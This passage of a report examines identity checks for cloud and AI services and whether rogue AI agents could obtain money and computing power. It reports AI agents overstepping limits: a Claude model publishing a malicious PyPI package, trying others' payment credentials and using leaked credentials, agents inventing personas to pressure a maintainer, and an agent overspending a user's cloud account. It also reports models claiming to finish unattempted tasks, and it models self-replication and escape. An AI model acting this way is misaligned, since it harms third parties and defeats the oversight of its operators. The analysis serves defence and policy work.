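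Egan and Heim anticipate that customers might split their work this way, as people split bank deposits to avoid a reporting limit. They expect AI developers to prefer one large cluster because the chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly. Splitting would therefore probably be inconvenient for a developer, but this reasoning doesn't apply to copies of an agent that can work independently.

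Egan and Heim did consider rogue AI. In a footnote, they imagine a model that spreads like a computer worm and seeks more computing power, and they recommend checking that anyone who obtains computing power is a legitimate legal entity. They also suggest light checks for all cloud customers and detailed investigation only for those near the threshold. An agent renting eight chips would have to pass the light checks. Egan and Heim thought an existing presidential order might provide the authority for these checks.

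### The US rule that never quite arrived

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US companies that rent out servers, storage and networks to verify the identity of foreign customers. Its main purpose was to make it harder for foreign hackers to use American servers.

The department's January 2024 proposal would require cloud providers to have a customer identification program, as banks do. They would collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, payment details and IP addresses, then verify the customer's identity. They would also have to make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same.

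The proposal covered free trials and rentals of any size, so it could have applied to an agent renting a single server. But it required full identification only for foreign customers. Someone with a stolen American identity could pose as a domestic customer, much as many North Korean IT workers have posed as American employees.

A separate part of the proposal would have made providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. That part was based on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The revocation didn't affect the 2021 order, which was the basis for the identity checks. The Commerce Department hadn't issued a final rule before the revocation and doesn't appear to have issued one since.

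Other US measures focus on China's access to advanced chips. Egan and Heim describe a July 2023 bill that would have banned support for the remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. They opposed a blanket ban because it could drive customers to other countries' cloud providers.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department apply export controls to remote access. The House passed versions in September 2024 and January 2026, but the bill also needs the Senate's approval to become law. Providers would need to know who their customers were to obey any resulting controls, though the act wouldn't set up a general identity check.

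The department also used its existing powers in May 2025 to warn cloud providers that they might need an export licence if they knew that a customer would train AI models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This gives providers a reason to investigate suspicious customers, but it has little relevance to an agent that rents a few chips under an ordinary-looking name.

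India went further in April 2022, when its computer emergency agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud providers and virtual private network (VPN) services, which hide a user's internet address, to keep customers' validated names, addresses and contact details for at least five years. Providers must also record why the customer wants the service. China requires real-name registration for many internet services, and its large cloud providers generally ask for it. The European Union has no general rule requiring cloud companies to check customers' identities as banks must under its KYC rules. The computing thresholds in its AI Act apply to model developers, not to the companies that rent them servers.

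### Tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, but it has repeatedly accused Chinese AI companies of using the model through fraudulent accounts. Their alleged aim was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a better one. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude.

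The first detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports a further accusation the company made in a letter to US senators. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* includes figures from the company's September report on misuse.

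| Date of accusation | Companies accused | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million from 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million from May to July |

The last two rows overlap in time, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The 3,500 accounts were in use at the peak, and the total over the three months may have been much higher.

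In the February case, accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each over the whole campaign. At the peak of the later campaign, they averaged roughly 850 each in a single day (nearly 3 million exchanges divided by 3,500 accounts). Attackers can afford to pay more for an account if they can get more work out of it before losing it.

Anthropic, which made these accusations, competes with the accused companies and supports export controls on China. It says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence, and that industry partners confirmed some of the identifications. It also says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies on 8 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The agencies' accusations make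 large-scale copying more credible but don't confirm the number of accounts.

The figures are good evidence that ordinary sign-up requirements don't stop a well-funded organisation. They don't show that tens of thousands of fraudsters passed a document and selfie check, because Anthropic published the first set two months before it began asking consumers for ID, and only some users had to verify during the later campaigns.

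Anthropic said that fraudsters had most often exploited its sign-up routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, and that it had strengthened verification for all three. The fraudsters also had accounts on other companies' cloud platforms, which also sell access to Claude. Stricter checks on Anthropic's own website wouldn't cover customers who sign up through those platforms.

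Much of the evidence came from what the accounts did after they were opened. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. In another case, a single network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its copying requests with those of unrelated customers to make the copying harder to spot. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

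### Buying access from someone else

Many people use these accounts without opening one themselves. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) draws largely on research by Zilan Qian to describe a grey market that sells American AI services to customers in China. The customers include students, professors, software developers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. Some suppliers obtain accounts or foreign phone numbers in bulk, while others handle payments or pass customers' requests on to the AI provider.

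According to Uren, intermediaries in the market get around stricter checks too. They create fake IDs to meet KYC requirements, and if those fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the verification. The FBI has reported the same switch from forgery to paid help among North Korean IT workers. Uren gives no success rates, so it's unclear how often the fake IDs fail.

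Customers may pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Sellers have several ways to keep prices low, so these discounts don't prove that passing an identity check costs almost nothing. They collect free credits meant for new users, divide one subscription among several people and sell records of customers' conversations to model developers. Some cheat by charging for an advanced model and supplying a cheaper one.

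Resale also spreads the cost of verifying an account across buyers. If a seller pays a recruit $1,000 to verify an account and 100 customers share it, each customer's share is $10.

Criminals also use resold access to AI models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* in November 2026, after seeing a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

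Martin doesn't say how many attackers used resellers and how many used open models. An attacker who runs an open model on their own computer has no account for an AI company to check. Attackers can also use someone else's account. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a paying customer's account.

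### Should these companies check everyone?

Customer checks can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the US and $274.1 billion worldwide on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. But they argue that their scheme would affect only a few customers of a few large providers. If a thorough investigation cost $10,000, it would add 0.02% to the cost of a $50 million training run.

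A small cloud rental firm may decide that it can't afford to check every customer, especially if its competitors don't check anyone. A $2 check takes a tenth of the revenue from a customer who spends $20. The firm could lose even more money by turning away genuine customers, since even one of the best liveness systems in RIVR refused nearly 5% of genuine users.

A universal scheme would also make privacy harder to protect. Egan and Heim's threshold relies on billing data, so the provider doesn't need to look at a customer's code or files. They concede that this makes it hard to verify what a customer is doing. Training and inference can both use a lot of computing power, and some services are designed so that the provider can't see the customer's data.

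Individuals worry about what happens to images of their documents and faces. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that Anthropic's announcement concerned some users. Anthropic replies that it doesn't use the images to train models and that its verification partner, Persona Identities, holds them. These are meaningful limits, but a thief who copied the stored images could still use them to impersonate those customers elsewhere.

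Customers and providers may also move abroad. Several VPN companies removed their servers from India after the 2022 order. Egan and Heim accept that the US could lose business by acting alone, and recommend an international body like the one that coordinates money laundering rules. They also think the US could pressure other countries by threatening to withhold its chips.

An international agreement would be much easier to enforce for large training runs than for small jobs. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with enough power for a large run, and only a minority of those have the necessary AI chips. Someone who needs eight chips has many more places to look, including small firms that a government may not know about.

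When a customer is a reseller, the provider may check it perfectly and still not know who is using the service. The 2024 US proposal would have extended identity checks to foreign resellers, and Egan and Heim want providers to investigate anyone to whom a large customer sublets computing power. Legitimate resellers could follow such rules, but the sellers in Uren's grey market exist to get around them.

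Providers can look for those sellers by sharing information. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of fraudulent activity with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other, and recommend official guidance. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their customer lists have in common without revealing the rest. It could show that a buyer had split an order between two providers, if the buyer used the same name, card or other identifier at both.

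## Can AI agents pass these checks or go around them?

An AI agent doesn't need to pass an identity check if it can use an account that somebody else has opened. The importance of identity checks at sign-up therefore depends on whether a criminal is directing the agent, a genuine customer has lost control of the agent's spending, or the agent has nobody's permission to use an account.

### Whose account does the agent use?

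The person who directs a misused agent usually supplies its accounts. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes an example from May 2026. Attackers probed METR's public systems for weaknesses, apparently seeking money and perhaps access to advanced AI models. They relied heavily on agents to automate the work, including attempts to log in and to trick staff. METR found no sign that they reached private data.

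The agents in that attack didn't have to apply for anything. If the attackers rented a model from an AI company, an identity check might have stopped them from opening an account or helped investigators find them later. But the company would have been checking the attackers, so it wouldn't have mattered whether their agents could get past a check.

An agent authorised by a genuine customer may still spend more than the customer wants. In May 2026, a hobbyist asked an agent to scan DN42, a network run by enthusiasts. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent rented five powerful servers from Amazon's cloud service for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Each time the setup failed, the agent repeated it and rented duplicates. The bill reached $6,531 in about 24 hours, though Amazon later reduced it to $1,894.

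No identity check failed here, because the account belonged to a real customer. The operator had set no spending limit, and the agent could rent a server without anyone's approval. Members of the network noticed the traffic and tried to stop the agent, but it kept running until the operator shut it down.

A spending limit would have helped only if it worked quickly. The agent spent an average of $272 an hour, so a $100 limit enforced before each purchase would have stopped it within about 22 minutes. But Wiggers reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* that cloud billing data lag roughly a day behind agents' spending, so an alert based on the bill could have arrived after nearly all the money was spent.

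More agents may soon be able to make this kind of mistake. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined over 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect agents to financial services. It found that new tools increasingly let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. The listings don't show how many people use the tools.

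A rogue agent that leaves its developer's or operator's computers needs somewhere else to run and has no lawful account holder to pay for computing. A bank or cloud company would not knowingly accept the agent as a customer. This is the only one of the three cases in which an agent might have to get through onboarding by itself.

### What official tests have found

AISI has tested some of the skills a rogue agent would need. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations announced in April 2025, measures whether an agent could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. It covers four abilities:

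- obtaining the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- obtaining money or computing power
- installing a working copy on new machines
- keeping access to those machines and avoiding human control

All seven models that AISI tested in the first round failed a simple simulated KYC check. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, and they were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. AISI concluded that without human helpers, models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system. It also expected scores on the KYC check to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out since the tests.

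The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, or 9 of them in their hardest versions. This is a fairly low bar, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.93^10). Failed attempts have no consequences in a laboratory, but a real provider might block the applicant after the third.

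The December 2025 report gives later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worst at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running.

This is a large improvement, but the 60% is a score across a range of tasks, not the pass rate for KYC checks. The wider set of 20 includes passing a KYC check and buying computing power, but AISI gives no separate pass rate for either in its summary.

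AISI warns that its tasks are simplified versions of real ones and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A rogue agent would have to complete several stages in a row without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, its chance of completing all four would be about 13% (0.6^4). That chance would rise if the agent could retry failed stages and fall if the provider linked its attempts.

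A simple simulated check also leaves out much of what real onboarding may include, such as official records, device history and a well-tested liveness check. A model that passed it might still fail at a careful bank. It could do better at the many firms with weak checks, since some commercial document systems in RIVR, the US government test, accepted more than a tenth of forgeries.

The scores could also be too low, because a model that refuses to forge a document in a test gets the same score as one that doesn't know how. In the April tests, AISI saw models refuse after noticing that they were in a simulation, give up early, or claim to have finished tasks they had not attempted.

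The posts AISI published up to late October 2026 include no newer self-replication results, so the latest official public scores still seem to be those from summer 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, and today's would probably score higher. One of the newer posts reports that raising the limit on an agent's computing power during a test changes its measured ability, so even an up-to-date score would depend partly on the limit the tester sets.

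As of December 2025, AISI had no evidence that models had tried to copy themselves unprompted. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect test score wouldn't show that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to.

### Six routes to money and computing power

An agent that can't pass an identity check can still get resources by avoiding the check or relying on a person who can pass it.

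| Route | Does an identity check stand in the way? | What else limits it? |
|---|---|---|
| New account | Yes at banks and most large crypto exchanges; often only a phone number or payment card at cloud and AI companies | Low starting limits, and providers that link or close suspicious accounts |
| Owner's account | No, because the owner has already passed | Spending limits, approval steps and the owner's attention |
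| Stolen credentials | No, because the victim has already passed | Spending limits, monitoring, and how soon the victim cancels the credentials |
| Human helper | Yes, but the helper can pass it honestly | The helper's price, and the risk that they keep the money or tell the police |
| Computing paid for in cryptocurrency, from a firm that doesn't check identity | No when renting; often yes when exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency | The agent needs cryptocurrency first, and the firm may have few machines |
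| Purchased hardware | Usually not for small purchases | Someone has to receive, install, power and connect it |

An identity check is the main obstacle in only the first row. It still affects the price of some other routes, because a helper can charge more if there is no cheap way to fake an identity. Several of the limits in the last column apply after the account is open, whether the user is a person or an agent.

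Incidents in 2026 are evidence for some of these routes. The DN42 case shows how much an agent can get through its owner's account when nobody has set a limit. Most of the other incidents involve stolen credentials or services that require little proof of identity.

### One stolen key instead of thousands of accounts

In March 2026, someone stole an API key from METR. A researcher there was running agents on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in the researcher's software had silently disabled the login. The attacker got one of the agents to reveal the key, which gave access to publicly available AI models, and used the key for three weeks.

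The usage was worth about $600,000, though the model's developer had given METR the credits for free. METR was slow to notice because its ordinary work also uses models heavily and produces many odd error messages. The key had no spending limit, and at the time METR had no way to set one.

If each new account were limited to $100 a month, someone would need 6,000 accounts to use $600,000 worth of AI in a month. Established customers have higher limits because the company trusts them, and a thief who steals a customer's key gets that customer's limit.

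Smaller organisations have the same problem. Wiggers describes a three-person agency that received a $14,000 bill for one day after attackers stole its cloud access keys and used them to run Claude.

The thief at METR seems to have been an outside attacker, and nothing in METR's account suggests a rogue agent. But an agent can use a stolen key just as a person can, and when Anthropic investigated its own models, it found that they had used stolen credentials.

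### When an agent couldn't get a phone number

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public repository for the programming language Python.

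To do this, the agent needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. It tried many email providers, then spent a long time looking for a phone number to register with. To buy one, it tried to use other people's payment service credentials and to find cryptocurrency, but neither attempt worked.

The model eventually found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked, registered there, opened its PyPI account and published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

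The phone requirement was a real obstacle. The model spent roughly a quarter of its 1,881 actions looking for an email account or a phone number, according to Anthropic's timeline. Sellers would charge about 26 cents on average to receive a code on a US number, so the model's main difficulty was probably that it had no money. An agent with a few dollars might have passed this check easily.

The requirement also didn't protect PyPI, because another email provider had looser requirements. Human fraudsters exploit the same weakness when they apply to the bank with the laxest check, but an agent can try dozens of providers without getting tired or bored.

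Anthropic later replayed parts of the incident and questioned the model. In one replay, the model answered that it would abort if it met an identity check that looked genuine. This is weak evidence that a KYC check would have stopped it, because the model often contradicted itself and more evidence that its surroundings were real didn't reliably change its behavior. It mostly stopped only when Anthropic told it outright that it was acting on the live internet.

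In a separate incident in July 2026, agents created accounts more successfully. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with internet access deliberately switched on. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get its malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

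GitHub doesn't normally ask new users for an identity document, so these invented people didn't have to pass a KYC check. They were minimal synthetic identities, with a username and some activity but no official records, though the agent needed them to convince only one person.

The agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and other agents working on the same exercise found and used them. If agents share accounts like this, one failure in a provider's onboarding check can let them all in. But an investigator who finds a shared account can look for everyone who logged in to it.

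These agents did not need to rent computers because their testers supplied them. The same was true of about 700 OpenAI agents that joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Greenblatt (2026) helped investigate the attack.

An agent could also misuse its developer's computers for much longer. The podcast host Robert Wiblin discusses a METR report on "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission inside an AI company. Such an agent would use some of the world's best computing equipment without going through customer onboarding, because the company isn't its own customer.

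### Has an agent defeated a KYC check on its own?

None of the incidents above involved an agent passing a KYC check by itself. The DN42 agent used its operator's account. The attackers who targeted METR were outsiders with a stolen key. The agents in the Anthropic and AISI incidents opened accounts at services that asked for little or no proof of identity.

This is only slightly reassuring, because most of these agents were working on difficult hacking exercises. They needed code or access, so they had little reason to open a bank account. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had goals beyond the exercise, and AISI also concluded that the agents were trying to complete their task. An agent trying to pay for its own computers would encounter KYC checks far more often.

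The first successful fraud by an AI agent could go unrecognised for a long time. Anthropic and AISI had complete records of what their agents did, and Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, but a bank sees only the application. If an agent opened an account with a stolen passport and a deepfake, the bank might never discover the fraud, and if it did, it would probably blame a human.

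It can also be hard to judge whether an agent acted on its own when a person shares the work with it. A criminal might supply the stolen documents and let an agent fill in the forms and answer the bank's questions. That would count as misuse, and several of the fraud cases in earlier sections could have worked this way without anyone but the criminals knowing.

### Would a lack of legal standing stop a rogue agent?

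METR argued in 2024 that rogue agents' lack of legal standing would not decisively stop them from obtaining computing power. An agent can't sign a contract in its own name or own a company. But a seller usually deals with whoever seems to be paying, and the agent needs only one seller to accept it or one person to buy on its behalf.

The case for this view rests largely on the number of sellers. Powerful chips are spread across large cloud companies, small rental firms, universities, offices and private homes in many countries. Rules for cloud customers vary by country, and a government that wants to attract AI businesses may choose looser ones. Closing every route would take more cooperation than governments have achieved even against money laundering.

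Suppose a model's weights take up 5 terabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips holds 640 gigabytes, so the weights alone need eight servers. With room for working memory, the model might need ten servers, or 80 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, they would cost about $115,000 a month.

One group of servers can run many copies of an agent at the same time. If it runs 100, each has to earn about $1,150 a month to cover the rent. Overseas IT workers earned about $682,000 in roughly three years, or around $18,000 a month, under one identity lent by an American. An agent that could do even a small part of a job like that would cover its costs, though it might need a human helper to get hired and paid.

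A smaller model would need fewer servers and less income, but it would be less capable. Either way, the agents would stay far below a reporting threshold designed for large training runs.

Sceptics accept much of this but doubt that rogue agents could become numerous enough to be dangerous. More agents mean more payments, more network traffic and more victims who complain, all of which help investigators find them. It may be easier to stop rogue agents from paying for computers than to prevent their crimes, because there are fewer sellers of advanced chips than potential victims of fraud. Legitimate companies and governments would also have far more computing power and could use their own AI systems to search for the rogue ones.

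People who worry about rogue agents reply that the agents could split into many small groups with separate accounts, so that finding one group wouldn't expose the rest. Police have struggled to eliminate criminal hacking groups that work this way. This is a good argument that a determined population of agents would be hard to wipe out, but it doesn't show that the population could keep growing. Some people who make the argument don't expect rogue agents to capture even 5% of the world's AI chips.

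Much of the disagreement comes down to two rates. Suppose groups of agents reinvest their profits and would grow in number by 20% a month if left alone, while defenders shut down a share d of them each month. The number of groups is then multiplied each month by:

1.2 × (1 − d)

The population shrinks if this is less than 1, which happens when d is above about 16.7%. Starting with 100 groups, a year would go like this:

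| Share shut down each month | Groups after 12 months |
|---|---|
| 5% | 482 |
| 15% | 127 |
| 25% | 28 |

These rates are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones because there is no known population of rogue agents to observe. The formula also holds only if each shutdown affects a single group. If several groups share an account, a supplier or a human helper, defenders could find them all at once, and the population would shrink faster.

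Identity checks affect this calculation even if agents can get around them. If stricter checks make a new group 50% more expensive to set up, the same profits produce growth of 13.3% a month instead of 20%. Defenders then need to shut down only about 12% of groups each month to make the population shrink. A check that only raises costs could therefore help a great deal if defenders were already shutting down almost enough groups, but very little if they were finding almost none.

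The size at which a population of agents becomes dangerous depends on what the agents can do. AISI says the consequences of self-replication could range from a nuisance, like an unusually persistent spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. A few hundred agents would be a minor problem if they sent spam, but they could do serious damage if they were skilled hackers working around the clock, even without a large share of the world's chips.

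## What would make identity checks harder to defeat?

Generative AI has most weakened the checks that judge appearances, because a more convincing fake gets a better score. A digital signature, by contrast, is a number calculated from some data and a secret key. It either matches the data or doesn't, so an image generator can't help a forger who doesn't have the key.

### How a passport chip resists forgery and copying

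ICAO's *A-System Requirements* sets out how to validate a passport chip. ICAO, the UN aviation agency, also writes the technical standards for passports. The minimum is passive authentication, which works like this:

1. Before issuing the passport, the government calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of each group of data on the chip, such as the portrait.
2. It signs the list of hashes with a secret key and stores the list and the signature on the chip.
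3. When someone reads the chip, software recalculates the hashes from the data and compares them with the list.
4. The software checks the signature with the government's public key, and checks a certificate showing that the key belongs to that government.

An example with small numbers shows why a forger can't simply change the portrait. Suppose the hash is 4 and the secret key is 7. The government raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone can check it with the public key, 3, because 16³ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 4. If a forger swaps the portrait and the hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, which doesn't match, and making a new one requires the secret key. Anyone could work out a key this small, but real keys can be hundreds of digits long.

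The bank's server can check the signature itself, so it doesn't have to trust the applicant's phone the way it must with camera video.

However, someone who has read a chip can copy its data and signature to another chip, and the copy will pass passive authentication. Signicat, which sells identity checks, calls the copying trivial with the right tools. The Government of Canada (2014) considered the risk insignificant, partly because a passport also has physical security features. That reasoning makes sense for a border officer holding the passport, but not for a bank that reads the chip through a customer's phone.

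Some chips therefore support a further check, such as active authentication. The chip holds its own secret key, which never leaves the chip, and the government's signature covers the matching public key. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it, and the server checks the signature. A copied chip doesn't have the secret key, and a recording of an earlier signature won't match a new number. But Privacy by Design lists active authentication as optional, so a bank that accepts passports from many countries will encounter some chips it can't test for copying.

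Neither check shows who is holding the passport, so a thief with a stolen one passes both. The NIST standard (Temoshok et al.) therefore requires another step, such as comparing the applicant's face with the passport portrait. A deepfake of the owner could defeat that step.

Reading the chip still makes the attacker's job harder, because a picture of a passport doesn't contain the chip's signature. The copies that victims sent to the man in the ABN AMRO case would have been useless at a bank that required a chip reading.

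Few banks can require every customer to pass a passport chip check, because only about half of Americans have a valid passport and an ordinary US driving licence has no such chip. If a bank also accepts a photographed licence, attackers can use that option to avoid the chip check.

Even so, the bank can make the fallback much stricter without turning away many honest customers if few of them need it. Suppose the document check has a strict setting that accepts 2% of forgeries and rejects 18% of genuine licences. It would turn away 178,200 of 990,000 genuine applicants. If 90% of the genuine applicants used a chip instead, it would turn away 17,820.

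### Licences and wallets on a phone

A mobile driving licence offers similar protection in an app. The state signs the licence data and ties them to a secret key in the phone's secure hardware. When a bank asks for the licence, the holder unlocks it with a PIN or fingerprint, and the phone uses the key to sign a response to that request. The bank can then tell that the data are genuine and came from the phone the state issued them to. The holder can also share only some details, such as proof of age without an address.

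A picture of the app's screen lacks this protection. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse mobile licences, possibly because a system built to photograph plastic cards can't check the signature.

The European Digital Identity Wallet applies the same idea across the EU. It will hold digital versions of documents such as identity cards, driving licences and education records, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

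Every EU country is supposed to offer a wallet by 24 December 2026, but most will be late. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 had delivered one. In early December, a senior Latvian official said practically no country would meet the deadline and expected a launch in the first half of 2027. The European Commission was still working on certification requirements, so some countries may have a working app that nobody can certify yet.

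Mobile licences are also far from universal in the United States. About 20 states issued them by the end of 2025, and having one is generally voluntary.

Wider use of signed digital credentials would still not stop all fraud. The signature proves that a government issued the credential, but the government may have issued it to the wrong person. If people can activate a digital wallet with a photographed card and a selfie, a fraudster who succeeds with one deepfake gets a signed credential that every bank will accept. The issuer can cancel it, but only after someone discovers the fraud.

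A thief could also steal a phone and learn its PIN. For most remote checks, the NIST standard accepts an unlocked digital credential without a selfie, so the thief would not need a deepfake and could not use one.

Accomplices can unlock their own phones and approve a request for someone else, and they may not realise what they are doing. NIST gives the example of someone who submits identity evidence to an attacker posing as an employer.

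### What the new US and EU rules require

NIST's 2025 guidelines define three levels of assurance, and an organisation chooses one according to the risk:

| Level | Where the check happens | Evidence | How the applicant proves ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remotely or in person | One item | A code sent to a validated address, a face comparison or another approved method |
| 2 | Remotely or in person | One item of the strongest kind, such as a passport with a readable chip, or two weaker ones | A face comparison, a digital credential or a code, with stricter rules for stronger evidence |
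| 3 | In person, or at the provider's kiosk with staff on video | Same as level 2 | Usually a face comparison, and the provider keeps a biometric sample |

The standard sets the same rules on deepfakes and injection for remote checks at levels 1 and 2. Providers must look for signs of a virtual camera or a tampered device and analyse every submitted image and video for manipulation. They must also test their detection software on available fakes and tell the organisations that rely on their checks how many fakes it missed. The standard recommends, but doesn't require, verifying the camera or device itself.

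Staff who check applicants over video calls must be trained to spot manipulated video. They must also make random requests, such as asking an applicant to move an object in front of their face.

The standard sets maximum error rates for forged documents and for attacks at the camera, but it only requires providers to test how well they detect manipulated media and disclose the results. A provider with a poor detector could therefore comply with this part of the standard by reporting how poorly it performed. Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that live capture and liveness checks can't stop every attack that uses manipulated media.

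Level 3 largely avoids the problem because the applicant doesn't supply the camera. At a kiosk, the provider must read the documents with its own scanners and sensors and protect the machine from tampering. This is much more secure than relying on the applicant's phone, but the applicant has to travel to the kiosk.

At Level 2, the provider can also avoid deepfakes more cheaply by mailing a code to a home address that it has validated with an authoritative source. A fraudster with 1,000 stolen identities would then have to collect letters from up to 1,000 addresses. Temoshok and colleagues expect this to deter large-scale attacks, though relatives could intercept a letter and criminals could have it forwarded.

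The EU's rules will bind private firms directly. The conditions for remote onboarding, so far set out in guidelines, will become binding EU law from July 2027, according to In Principle's legal commentary *Remote onboarding of new customers*. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) drafted the detailed standards and sent them to the European Commission for adoption. AMLA proposes that the standards apply six months after they enter into force.

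The February 2026 draft gave signed credentials strong priority over remote document inspection. Springlex's *Article 7 Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis* (2026) reproduces the relevant part. A firm checking a customer remotely would have to use an electronic ID that met EU security standards, or a qualified trust service. The firm could inspect a document remotely only if those options weren't available or the customer couldn't reasonably be expected to provide them, and it would have to justify this to its supervisor.

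The European Banking Federation's *EBF feedback on AMLA Draft Regulatory Technical Standards (RTS)* (2026) objected that the draft in effect gave priority to tools that weren't yet widely available. The law firm HSF Kramer pointed out that it was unclear when an electronic ID counted as unavailable. The delays to the wallet support both complaints, because the new rules could start to apply just months after many countries launch their wallets.

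AMLA revised the February text after receiving 325 responses. The final draft, *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (AMLA, 2026), emphasises flexibility and a choice of options. It covers documents, electronic credentials and alternative digital methods, according to *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* (Liang, 2026). The February wording is therefore a poor guide to exactly what firms will have to do.

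For remote document inspection, the February draft required firms to check that the applicant was the person in the document's photograph, protect the connection and stop if they had doubts. It set no maximum error rates and didn't mention deepfakes or injection. Specific testing duties apply elsewhere, for example to qualified trust service providers, which face an end-2026 deadline for tests that include injection attacks, according to *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026).

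### Catching accounts that passed the first check

After onboarding, a firm can monitor an account's activity. This works even if the customer's documents and face were real, because a money mule's account may still receive money from strangers and send it on within minutes.

Spending limits give the firm time to notice. Suppose a fraudster keeps all the money that an account can move. The table shows how long the account must survive to recover what it cost:

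| Daily limit | Account that cost $150 | Account that cost $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | About 7 hours | 2 days |
| $50 | 3 days | 20 days |

A low limit and an expensive account reinforce each other. If the bank usually finds bad accounts within a week, only the account in the bottom right corner loses money. But the limit also restricts honest new customers, and a patient fraudster can behave well until the bank raises it.

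Transaction monitoring looks for suspicious patterns of payments. Like liveness checks, it can flag far more genuine customers than attackers, because attackers are rare. In the earlier example of a million applicants, 330 attackers and 942,480 genuine customers got accounts. If monitoring caught 80% of the attackers and wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine customers, it would flag 264 attackers and about 9,400 genuine customers. Closing every flagged account would shut out about 36 genuine customers for each attacker, so someone has to investigate the flagged accounts first.

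Repeated identity checks are most useful against accounts that have changed hands. If a bank asks for a new selfie before a large payment and compares it with the one from onboarding, the selfie of someone who bought the account won't match. The check fails if the seller is willing to take another selfie, and some North Korean schemes already pay people to appear on camera. Repeated checks also give the software more chances to refuse genuine customers. At a 4.8% error rate, four independent checks a year would wrongly refuse about 18% of genuine customers at least once.

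Firms can also check whether one person is behind several accounts. The NIST standard lets a provider compare a new applicant's face with those of all its existing customers, as long as no more than 1 search in 1,000 produces a false match. A provider with a million applicants a year could have up to 1,000 false matches. A person must review a match before the provider refuses anyone. A search like this might have exposed the Amsterdam defendant sooner, because he blended his own face into dozens of selfies.

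When firms share fraud data, an attacker caught at one bank can't simply start again at the next. US law lets banks share information about suspected money laundering, and the new EU rules allow some partnerships to do the same. But if a bank records a stolen identity as fraudulent without marking its owner as the victim, every other bank may refuse that person as a customer.

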